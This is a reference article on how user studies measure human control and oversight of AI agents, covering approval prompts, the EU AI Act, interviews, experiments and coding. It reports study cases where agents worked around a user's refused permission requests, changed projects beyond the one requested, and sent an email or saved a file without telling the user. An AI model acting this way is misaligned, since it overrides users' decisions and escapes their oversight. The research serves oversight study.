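# Measuring human control over AI systems in user studies

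## What controlling an AI system involves, and how user studies examine it

User studies of human control over AI examine whether the people who use or supervise an AI system can direct it, notice when it goes wrong and change what it does. Researchers interview these people, watch them work or test them in experiments. The systems studied include partly automated cars, decision aids, recommender systems and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps on a person's behalf.

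Suppose someone asks an agent to book three days in Lisbon for under 600 euros. The agent searches for flights, reads the person's calendar, compares hotels and fills in forms. Before some of these steps, it displays an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow or refuse the next action. Reading the calendar seems harmless, but it is riskier to pay for a non-refundable room or send a colleague an unrequested email proposing to move Thursday's meeting. For each of these actions, the person may see only one line of text and two buttons. After ten harmless requests, they may well allow the eleventh without reading it, so the trip can go wrong even though they had full power to refuse.

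So researchers can't tell from the screen design alone whether this person controls the agent. They also have to look at what the person does, what happens as a result, and how much in control the person feels, and these findings can support different conclusions.

### From operating to supervising

On an ordinary booking website, nothing happens until the traveller clicks. An AI agent acts by itself while the traveller supervises. This role is called human oversight, and the person in it is the overseer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its workings or output create a risk. To intervene, overseers need enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough influence over the system to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also expect an organisation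 to appoint and train its overseers. A hospital can do this for a senior radiologist who audits an AI tool's readings of head scans, but nobody appoints or trains the traveller.

People were moving from operating systems to supervising them, and worrying about the change, long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who saw the human operator as unreliable and inefficient automated whatever they could. The operator kept an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support. These tasks were mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

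Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. Someone who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may have become a beginner again, yet they have to step in when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions. They also need to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge described operators of manually run plants who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare.

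Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot stay attentive for long when little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a log does not ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper when engineers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. The operator then cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

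Only some of this applies to the traveller. Fine manual skill hardly matters, and a half-finished booking can usually stay on the screen overnight, whereas a crew must stabilise an aircraft in flight. The problem of catching up is almost the same. A person who gets an approval prompt at step 40 may know very little about the previous 39 steps, and some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

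The tasks that AI systems complete have meanwhile become longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, expresses their length as a "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains this as the time people need for software tasks that an AI has an even chance of solving. The model's own running time can be quite different. METR's original plot showed the length of these tasks doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update of November 2026 adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure. For oversight, the even chance matters as much as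 the length, because a model at its horizon fails about half the time, and on a real job someone has to check work they did not do to find out whether it succeeded.

Fithian re-estimated the horizon from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Multiples of the horizon therefore need careful interpretation, because going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

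Models are weaker at tasks that cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. People therefore still have to do the work that requires judgement, much as Bainbridge's operators had to do the tasks that designers could not automate.

### Why researchers measure control

A missed error can injure someone or cost them money. A person who must answer for what a system does should have some way to change what it does, and many people want a say in what software does on their behalf. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

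There is also a legal reason to run user studies. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces. An engineer can confirm that a stop button works, but it takes a study with people to find out whether an overseer would realize in time that they should press it.

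Article 14 does not apply yet. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives two starting dates for the high-risk rules:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, among them remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates under the laws in Annex I

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the Act after technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance had fallen behind schedule. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for showing that oversight of their systems is effective. The agent that books a trip to Lisbon would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk class, so the legal duty explains only part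 of the research.

### Interviews, observation and experiments

Some researchers study control qualitatively, collecting detailed accounts and observations from a fairly small number of people. Others run quantitative experiments, setting the conditions and comparing measurements across a larger group.

A qualitative researcher studying the Lisbon agent might interview twenty of its users about the last time it did something they had not wanted. Interviews reveal people's reasons and expectations, but they depend on memory, and people seldom remember a prompt they did not read. Observation avoids this problem because the researcher sits beside the user, or records the screen, and sees which prompts the user glances at. In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they work. This exposes misunderstandings as they happen, though talking can slow people down and make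 them more careful than usual. Workshops bring several people together to criticise a design or sketch a better one.

Researchers commonly analyse the resulting transcripts and notes by thematic coding, in which they attach short labels, or codes, to passages and then group the codes into themes. For example, "I just click yes by now" and "they all look the same to me" might both get the code "habitual approval", which might then be grouped into a theme about prompts that have lost their meaning. Often two researchers code the same material separately and discuss where they differ. This analysis can show that a problem exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is, because twenty volunteers are too few and aren't a random sample of users. Design teams often begin with a formative study, a small early study of this sort whose findings shape a later design or experiment.

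An experiment can show whether a change to the system makes a difference. Suppose a team suspects that people would catch more mistakes if each prompt stated the price and the refund terms. The team recruits 200 people and randomly assigns each to the old prompt or the new one. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the detailed prompt would probably be more careful to begin with. Random assignment spreads careful and careless people across both groups, apart from chance differences that the statistics allow for.

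This is a between-participants comparison, since each person sees only one version. In a within-participants comparison, everyone uses both versions, and usually half the people start with each. This takes fewer participants because the researcher compares each person with themselves. But experience with the first version carries over to the second. Someone who has just caught the agent making a mistake will check the next booking more carefully, whichever prompt comes with it.

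The team must also decide what to measure. Rating scales are quick and inexpensive. Participants mark how far they agree with a statement such as "I felt in charge of the booking", or fill in an established questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, which measures workload. However, what people report may differ from what they can do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of AI explanations, which are displays meant to show why a model gave its answer. Explanations tended to raise people's ratings of their own understanding of the model, but had mixed effects on tests of that understanding, such as predicting what the model would do.

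Logs record behaviour directly by automatically capturing every click, edit and pause. Rong and colleagues found that some studies measure the agreement rate, which is how often people go along with the system. This rate is ambiguous on its own, because accepting every suggestion is right only if all the suggestions are good. Researchers therefore often insert a known fault, called a seeded error, such as a hotel booking for the wrong week, and count how many people notice it.

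Researchers deciding how many faults to plant have to balance realism against sample size. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Similarly, study participants who meet a fault in every third booking may become far more suspicious than they would be at home, where the agent is usually right. Planting a single fault mostly avoids this problem, but each participant then supplies only one yes-or-no answer, so the study needs many more people.

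Before collecting data, careful teams preregister the study by publishing a dated record of their hypothesis, the number of participants and the planned analysis. Readers can then see whether the team later switched to a comparison that happened to give a better result.

In an invented example, 40 of the 100 people with the old prompt catch the wrong week, compared with 55 of the 100 with the new one. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 29 points. Over many repetitions of the study, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value about 95% of the time. The p-value, which is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the new prompt had no effect, is about 0.03. The team may call the result statistically significant because this is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The interval is more informative than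 the p-value for someone deciding whether to adopt the new prompt, since it includes both a negligible gain and a very large one.

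## What counts as human control

"Control" can mean four things in a user study of an AI system. Counting how many people catch the system's mistake when it books a hotel for the wrong week measures only one of them.

### Four senses of control

Authority is the power a system gives a person to direct, stop, change or undo what it does, whether or not the person uses it. If an AI booking agent has to wait for permission before it pays, the traveller has authority over the payment even while asleep. A researcher can test for this authority without participants by pressing "refuse" and checking that the payment stops.

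Exercised control is what a person visibly does to direct or check a system. For example, a traveller using an AI system to book a trip might edit the itinerary, open the refund terms, refuse a payment, or take over and book the hotel themselves. Logs and screen recordings capture all of these actions.

Effective control is the degree to which a person's actions bring the outcome closer to what was wanted. It is harder to measure than exercised control, because the researcher has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without those actions. A traveller who rejects a good hotel and ends up in a worse one has exercised control, but not effectively. Someone also has to decide what was wanted. Researchers can settle this in advance by seeding an error that is wrong whatever the traveller's taste in hotels, such as a room booked for the wrong week.

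Felt control is a person's sense of being in control. Participants can report it on a rating scale, or researchers can infer it from indirect signs.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control in general as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This is closest to effective control, but it usefully excludes cases where a traveller gets the right hotel by luck or the agent would have booked it regardless. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The traveller may lose control over which airline they fly with but still control whether they go to Lisbon. If an employer restricts the agent to approved hotels, the employer gains control that the traveller loses.

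### Agency, autonomy, trust and oversight

Much of the research on human control uses the words "agency" and "autonomy" instead of "control". In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) used the two words between 1990 and 2022. They searched leading journals and the field's main conference, found 207 papers and kept the 161 that discussed the agency or autonomy of people.

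Only 58 of the 161 papers gave an explicit definition. In another 47, the reviewers could infer a meaning from how the words were used, and in 55 the meaning was unclear or inconsistent. One paper on a two-player game first tied agency to making decisions rather than merely carrying them out, but then reported that the players who gave the orders wanted more agency in the action, such as shooting the monsters themselves.

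The reviewers found that authors meant very different things:

- carrying out actions oneself (122 papers)
- making choices (99)
- getting outcomes that fit one's values, whoever brings them about (41)
- forming those values in the first place (24)

Eighty papers dealt only with what people could materially do, 46 only with what people experienced, and 33 with both. They looked at control over time scales from a single button press to years of someone's life, and control at one scale can conflict with control at another. For example, people who block their own access to distracting websites give up some freedom for the evening to pursue a longer-term goal.

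Bennett and colleagues concluded that agency and autonomy are "umbrella constructs", broad labels for ideas that may or may not belong together. They would keep both words but want researchers to state which aspect they are studying. The review is limited because only one author coded all the papers, though a second independently coded 13 of them. It also searched for "agency" and "autonomy", which reveals little about researchers who write about "control". Still, most of the papers contained no definition, and checking for one takes little interpretation.

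Agency is the capacity to act and cause things, and psychologists use "sense of agency" for the experience of doing so. A traveller who presses "allow" to let an AI system book a trip, then sees a confirmation, may have a strong sense of having caused the booking and still feel that they are not in control of the trip. Autonomy is living by one's own goals and values. It may increase when the traveller hands over the booking and spends the evening on something they care about. Engineers who call a machine autonomous mean only that it runs without help, so "increasing autonomy" can describe a gain for the person or for the machine.

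Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, and it differs from control. Airline passengers trust the pilot but control nothing, while a suspicious traveller can check every step of an agent's booking without trusting the agent. Human oversight is an activity, and it also differs from control. Someone can monitor an agent without being able to intervene, or direct it with good instructions and never monitor it.

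### What makes an overseer effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective at this if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

- Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.
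- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about their decision situation. They need some grasp of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which means of intervening exist and what each would achieve, though their knowledge need not be complete.
- Self-control means that the person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders off.
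- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to do the job properly, reducing risks while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

The last condition separates control from oversight. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly. This person has effective control by their own standards, since they get the outcomes they want, but they are an ineffective overseer because they add to the risk they are supposed to reduce.

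Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, an overseer who could not have known about a risk is not morally responsible for failing to avert it, even if averting it was part of their job. They deliberately don't specify how much knowledge and power is "sufficient", since a factory and an admissions office need different amounts. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This is reasonable as philosophy, but it gives researchers no threshold for deciding whether oversight is effective. The same measure can also either improve oversight or weaken it. For example, overseers who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, or they may let a bad output stand because they can't think of a good enough explanation for overriding it.

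These conditions concern what the overseer brings to the task, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve it. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it, even when the system has raised no alarm. Synergy requires the person to step in when the system is wrong and not when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

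An invented example shows how much the last two can differ. An agent gets 90 of 100 bookings right, and a person working alone would get 85 right. When the person reviews the agent's work, they correct 4 of the 10 bad bookings but also replace 5 good ones with bad ones. This leaves 89 bookings right, one fewer than without the review. If the person had trusted the agent more, they would have kept the five good bookings, but they might also have missed some of the four errors they corrected. A study that counts only the errors people catch would miss the five good bookings they replaced.

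### Gates and switches

An approval prompt and a stop button both let a person prevent an action, but they differ in what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its classification on that difference. A person is "in the loop" if a decision process cannot produce any output without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them from outside. For example, if a traveller falls asleep before responding, an agent that needs approval does not book a room, but one that only allows thirty seconds for a veto does.

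At level 5 of a well-known ten-level scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more small increase in automation, although it changes the kind of causal role the person has.

Baum and Laux hold that a human overseer has to be prepared for the role and able to monitor consciously and intervene, but need not take part in every decision. Someone who has to approve every decision and does so without judgement is a necessary link in the process, but not an overseer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". One person can be both a necessary link and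 an overseer, but Baum and Laux see a conflict between the roles, since people who help to run a process have less distance from which to judge it.

The distinction has legal consequences. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as requiring a person in the decision chain. Someone who approves decisions with little scrutiny could satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so according to Baum and Laux it may protect people better, even though it does not require a person to take part in each decision.

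Correction from outside can also happen at different times. In synchronous oversight, a person watches the system as it runs and can stop an output before it takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, they review past behaviour and change what the system does next. In a study by Faas and colleagues, for example, eight university tutors reviewed logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. By the time a tutor found a bad answer, the student had already read it. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits before the system runs. For example, someone may be able to adjust the distance at which a car's emergency brakes engage, even though nobody can correct the braking as it happens.

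Where a person falls in this classification depends on how one draws the boundaries of the process. For example, a driver may have to confirm every lane change while the car chooses the route. Baum and Laux also leave moral responsibility aside, unlike the philosophers who developed the standard of meaningful human control. That standard requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its behaviour be traceable to a responsible person (tracing).

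### Five test cases

The four senses of control come apart in the following cases.

| Case | Authority | Exercised control | Effective control | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approver who always says yes | Yes | Clicks, but no checks | None | High or low |
| A slider connected to nothing | None | Yes | None | Possibly high |
| An overseer who sees an error but may not act | None | Checks only | None | Probably low |
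| A working stop button nobody knows about | Yes | None | None | None from the button |
| A good rule set in advance, with no later intervention | Yes | Before the run | Yes | High or low |

If an approver accepts every booking, the trips turn out as they would have without approval prompts. Concluding that the approver has no control assumes that they would accept a bad booking too. An attentive approver who has seen only good bookings would produce the same log. Researchers can tell the two apart only by deliberately inserting a bad booking and checking whether the approver rejects it. Baum and Laux make a related point about an overseer who watches and deliberately does nothing. The overseer does not change the output, but would have stopped a defective one.

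Sterz and colleagues call options like the slider "pseudo-options" because the person only seems to influence the system. Moving the slider still counts as exercised control, since the person is trying to direct what happens. The person may also feel in control. Bennett and colleagues found experiments in which people had a sense of agency over events they had not influenced. A researcher who relied on logs and rating scales could therefore conclude that the slider gave people a great deal of control, and would discover the mistake only by testing the system itself.

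An overseer who is not allowed to act has epistemic access without causal power, though this is less clear if they have a working stop button that their employer forbids them to press. Gaube and colleagues count permission as part of the capability to intervene. That seems right, because a study that examined only the interface would attribute to this person a power they can use only by disobeying. If they can report an error to a colleague who is allowed to act, they regain some control through the organisation.

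The person with the hidden stop button, by contrast, has causal power but not the knowledge to use it. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes something close to this in the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic flight-control system called MCAS. Its designers believed that the system could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. An inspector who only checked that an override existed would have missed the problem.

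Measuring control by counting interventions is hardest when a person sets a good rule in advance. Suppose a traveller tells an agent never to book a room without free cancellation, then goes to bed. The agent would otherwise have booked a cheap non-refundable room, so the rule improved the outcome, but the log for that night contains no human action. Baum and Laux count this as anticipatory involvement only if the traveller can see how the agent behaves and revise the rule. A choice that nobody can revisit is part of the design. Setting the rule also doesn't make the traveller an overseer, because an overseer must be prepared to monitor the agent and step in. The rule helps only with problems the traveller foresaw, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending an email to the wrong colleague.

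### "A person approved each step"

After something goes wrong, an organisation may argue that the system was under human control because a person approved each step. This argument depends on several premises, most of them unstated.

1. The agent took no step without approval. This depends on what counts as a step. The agent may ask before it pays for a hotel but not before it discards forty other hotels, and the person never sees that choice.
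2. The person could have refused, and refusal would have made a difference. The button may be a pseudo-option, or the agent may respond to a refusal by proposing nearly the same thing again. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure can remove causal power too, if the chance to override lasts only a split second.
3. The person knew enough to judge each step. One line of text rarely provides that, and information from the system can distort judgement as well as support it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then pays more attention to whatever fits the score.
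4. Each approval expressed a judgement. People can click without judging, and approval of every decision tends to turn into rubber-stamping when there are many to get through, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).
5. If each step was acceptable, so was the whole. A flight for 270 euros, a hotel for 290 and an airport transfer for 45 may each look reasonable, but together they break a budget of 600.

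If the argument's first two premises are true, the person had authority, which is worth having because they could have stopped the agent at any prompt if they had become suspicious. But people usually use the argument to conclude that the person is also answerable for the result. According to Sterz and colleagues, being answerable also requires knowledge and self-control, and an approval log does not provide evidence of either.

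### Whether more automation means less control

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, rejects the general rule that a person loses control as an agent takes over more of the work, though the discussion so far seems to support it. He traces the rule to a list of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, running from full human control to full computer autonomy. On a single scale like this, every move towards automation is a move away from human control. The six levels engineers use to classify self-driving cars also form a single scale.

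Shneiderman replaces the single scale from human control to automation with two separate dimensions, so a system can be high or low on each. A piano offers a great deal of human control and little automation. An airbag is highly automated and leaves the person no control, because there is no time to act. A mousetrap offers little of either. He thinks designers of complex systems should usually aim for a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus, aperture and colour balance while the photographer chooses the composition and the moment. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022), he adds the programmable thermostat, which gives people better control of room temperature because it is automatic.

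The same essay distinguishes control by time frame. A thermostat manages the heating from minute to minute, while the homeowner sets temperatures for the day and switches to cooling in summer. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth choose the destinations and handle equipment failures. In aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond and pilots fly the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and managers use flight data to plan maintenance from week to week. Asking whether a human or a machine controls an airliner therefore makes little sense without specifying a time frame.

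Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. If it means performing each action, then people lose control of any task a machine takes over, and the single line from human control to automation is correct almost by definition. Shneiderman mostly means people's power to get the results they want. In that sense, the thermostat is a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the general rule that more automation means less control.

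Shneiderman wrote in 2020 that combining high automation with high human control was still at the research frontier for complex and poorly understood tasks. He also warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Excessive human control lets drivers speed, but a car that could not go more than 20 miles per hour over the limit would also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

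His examples also tend to be systems whose results people can easily see. A homeowner notices a cold room and turns up the thermostat. Someone who delegates a week of work to an agent controls the longer time frame only if they find out what happened in the shorter ones. Bainbridge's plant operators had trouble finding this out.

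## What interviews and observation reveal about control

A log may record that a traveller approved an agent's payment for a room within two seconds, but not why. The traveller may have trusted the agent, grown tired of prompts or believed that they could cancel the room later, and the system would need a different change in each case. Researchers have to ask people or watch them work to learn which reason applied.

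### Choosing people and asking about events

Qualitative researchers seldom draw a random sample, because they need people who have had the experience they are studying. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied how software developers oversee agents that write and change code. They started with professional contacts and asked them to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. A short questionnaire then screened out anyone who did not use agents for work at least weekly. Most of the 17 developers they interviewed had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers wanted experienced people partly because problems that trouble experts are probably worse for everyone else.

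Many researchers stop when new interviews no longer produce new ideas, a point they call saturation, instead of calculating a sample size. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they answer agents' permission requests. They stopped after 18 interviews because few new ideas had come up after the twelfth and none in the last two. Saturation suggests that another interview with a similar person would add little, though interviews with different kinds of people might still produce many new ideas.

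General questions, such as "Do you check what the agent does?", tend to get general and rather flattering answers, so interviewers often ask about particular events. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes interviews in which the researcher selects one or more past incidents and uses prepared questions to find out what people did and why. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes a related technique for unusual events that demand expert judgement. Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988, in a project with fire commanders.

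A researcher studying the Lisbon agent could ask the traveller about the night it booked a non-refundable room, including what was on the screen when they pressed "allow", what they expected to happen, and what else they could have done. The answers would help distinguish a traveller who had no way to refuse from one who could have refused but saw no reason to.

Observation depends less on memory than interviews do. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues (reported faults or requested changes) in real software. The developers had already contributed to these projects, so they had some basis for judging the agent's work. They resolved about half the issues. Other researchers follow the same people for longer, including one team that observed university tutors for three months.

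### From a remark to a theme

An engineering manager told Dhanorkar and colleagues about updating a deny list, which sets out what an agent may not do, for cases "where I don't want the agent to ever delete something". In the first round of analysis, Dhanorkar gave passages like this short codes based on the participants' own words, including "set deny lists". In the second, Dhanorkar grouped the codes into 13 broader ones. Deny lists belong under "a priori control", which covers the limits and instructions that a developer gives an agent before handing over a task. In the third, Dhanorkar and Passi arranged the broader codes into two themes, the forms that oversight takes and the shortcuts that developers use. The manager's remark became evidence that oversight begins before the agent starts work.

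These steps involve choices. The two researchers at first disagreed about whether to merge a priori control, in which a developer sets limits in advance, and co-planning, in which a developer works out a plan with the agent, into one category called "control". After going back to the data, they decided that setting limits in advance differs from actively steering an agent. Other researchers could have read the same transcripts accurately and still merged the two.

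Some teams measure how often two people independently give a passage the same code. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports 91% agreement between coders on written comments from 20 students who had used an AI agent. Coders would sometimes agree even if they assigned codes at random, so researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance. Kappa in this study was 0.84. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 44% agreement, since (0.91 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) is 0.84.

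In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) found measurements of agreement between coders in only about one in nine qualitative papers from two leading conferences between 2016 and 2018. They consider measurement useful when several people apply an existing set of codes, or when a team wants to report counts. It can do harm while researchers are still developing the codes, because pressure to agree may make them less sensitive to complicated ideas. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined 919 publications that cite the earlier paper. They want researchers to trace how they reached their interpretation instead of relying on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices".

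A high kappa shows that two people use a label in the same way, but the label may still be misleading. Salerno and colleagues therefore also had a researcher from outside the analysis trace a sample of their findings back to the transcripts. The researcher found no substantive problems, although some excerpts made sense only alongside the interviewer's questions.

### Control before, during and after a run

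Besides a priori control and co-planning, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified two later forms of oversight, real-time monitoring of the agent's work and post hoc review of the result. The sequence partly reflects their interview guide, which covered what people did before, during and after a run, and they warn against treating the sequence as an exact description.

These developers could configure their agents, yet several felt that they had little control over what an agent did. Some kept the default settings. Most rarely watched an agent at work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it usually finished within about a minute. When they noticed a problem during a run, they could not reliably correct the agent. One developer had learned to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, because redirecting it, though seemingly a finer form of control, did not work.

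The developers talked most about post hoc review. One read every line that an agent wrote for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Many took shortcuts by judging the work by the agent's plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimming, or trusting the agent on matters they could not judge. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This developer exercised a good deal of control but knew too little about the language for anyone to assume that the control was effective.

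Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how checking only the result can fail. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a team that tests how well agents do ordinary laboratory work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer was within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the problem only by reviewing how the agent had produced the number, which was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

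In a second case, checking a graph would catch one error but miss another. The team's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. But this check would miss another error that Ryo described. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

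Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices: post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering. Steering covers both the limits people set in advance and the guidance they give while planning, which Dhanorkar and Passi had treated as separate. Passi worked on both studies, so the similarity between the two lists is weak evidence that other researchers would arrive at the same categories.

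The laboratory team also argued about how much to steer the agent. A short prompt left the agent to choose its own method, but a detailed one might "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent merely assembled what the scientists had already worked out. Ordinary users face this problem too, because if they specify every step, they keep control of the method but do much of the work.

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components:

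- knowledge of what the system can and cannot do
- observation of what it is doing
- control over how it works, such as limits on its tools and data
- intervention in time to prevent or repair a failure

They argue that intervention depends on the other three, and that the companies building agents tend to provide ways to intervene but not enough help in knowing when to. "Control" here is close to what this reference calls authority. The fly cases support the argument well, since a pause button would not have helped anyone who believed the analysis was going correctly. The cases provide less evidence about real-time monitoring, because the team did not watch its agents continuously and mostly examined their work afterwards. The team was also looking for faults, which a busy user may not be.

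The finding that developers rarely watch their agents may already be out of date. Dhanorkar and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, and agents can now take on much longer tasks. After their 2026 interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. This does not show that habits have changed, since people can step in when necessary without watching often.

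### What people mean by yes and no

Interviews by Salerno and colleagues show that a user's answer to a permission request can be ambiguous. One practitioner refused several requests while an agent was looking for the cause of a fault. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do", the practitioner said. The agent may have found a legitimate alternative, but the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits they had set. They may have meant to rule out the whole approach, while the agent treated each refusal as applying to one action.

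A user's approval can be just as unclear. Another practitioner gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. This was overreach, even though the agent stayed within its permissions. People also approve requests for reasons unrelated to the request itself. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another described approving requests without much thought when in a rush to deliver. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval is poor evidence of what a person wants.

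In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, students objected to an action that many people would say they had requested. All 20 were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. They used OpenClaw, an agent that can send messages, write files and run commands, for five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 and wrote down what was most confusing or risky.

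The second task was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing it to the student first. The students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four. Trust was lowest for the email task. In their comments, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still considered the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent went further than they would have authorised.

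On this account, students regretted that the agent exceeded its authority, not that its output was wrong. The evidence that students wanted to check the email before it was sent is strong, but it is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority, because sending the email was part of the task. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". That is partly a worry about output, since a preview would have let the student catch a missing detail. The email task also had the lowest average success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others. The question asked for the most confusing or risky aspect, so 20 comments about risk do not show that 20 people felt regret.

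The scheduling task gives a smaller but clearer example. The agent produced a useful timetable but also saved a file without telling the student, and 8 of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them. Their complaint was about the agent's undisclosed action and hardly about the quality of its work. Every student did the tasks in the same order with the same version of one agent, OpenClaw, so the study cannot separate the effect of sending an email from the effects of task order or OpenClaw's design.

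### Drivers who interrupted a simulated assistant

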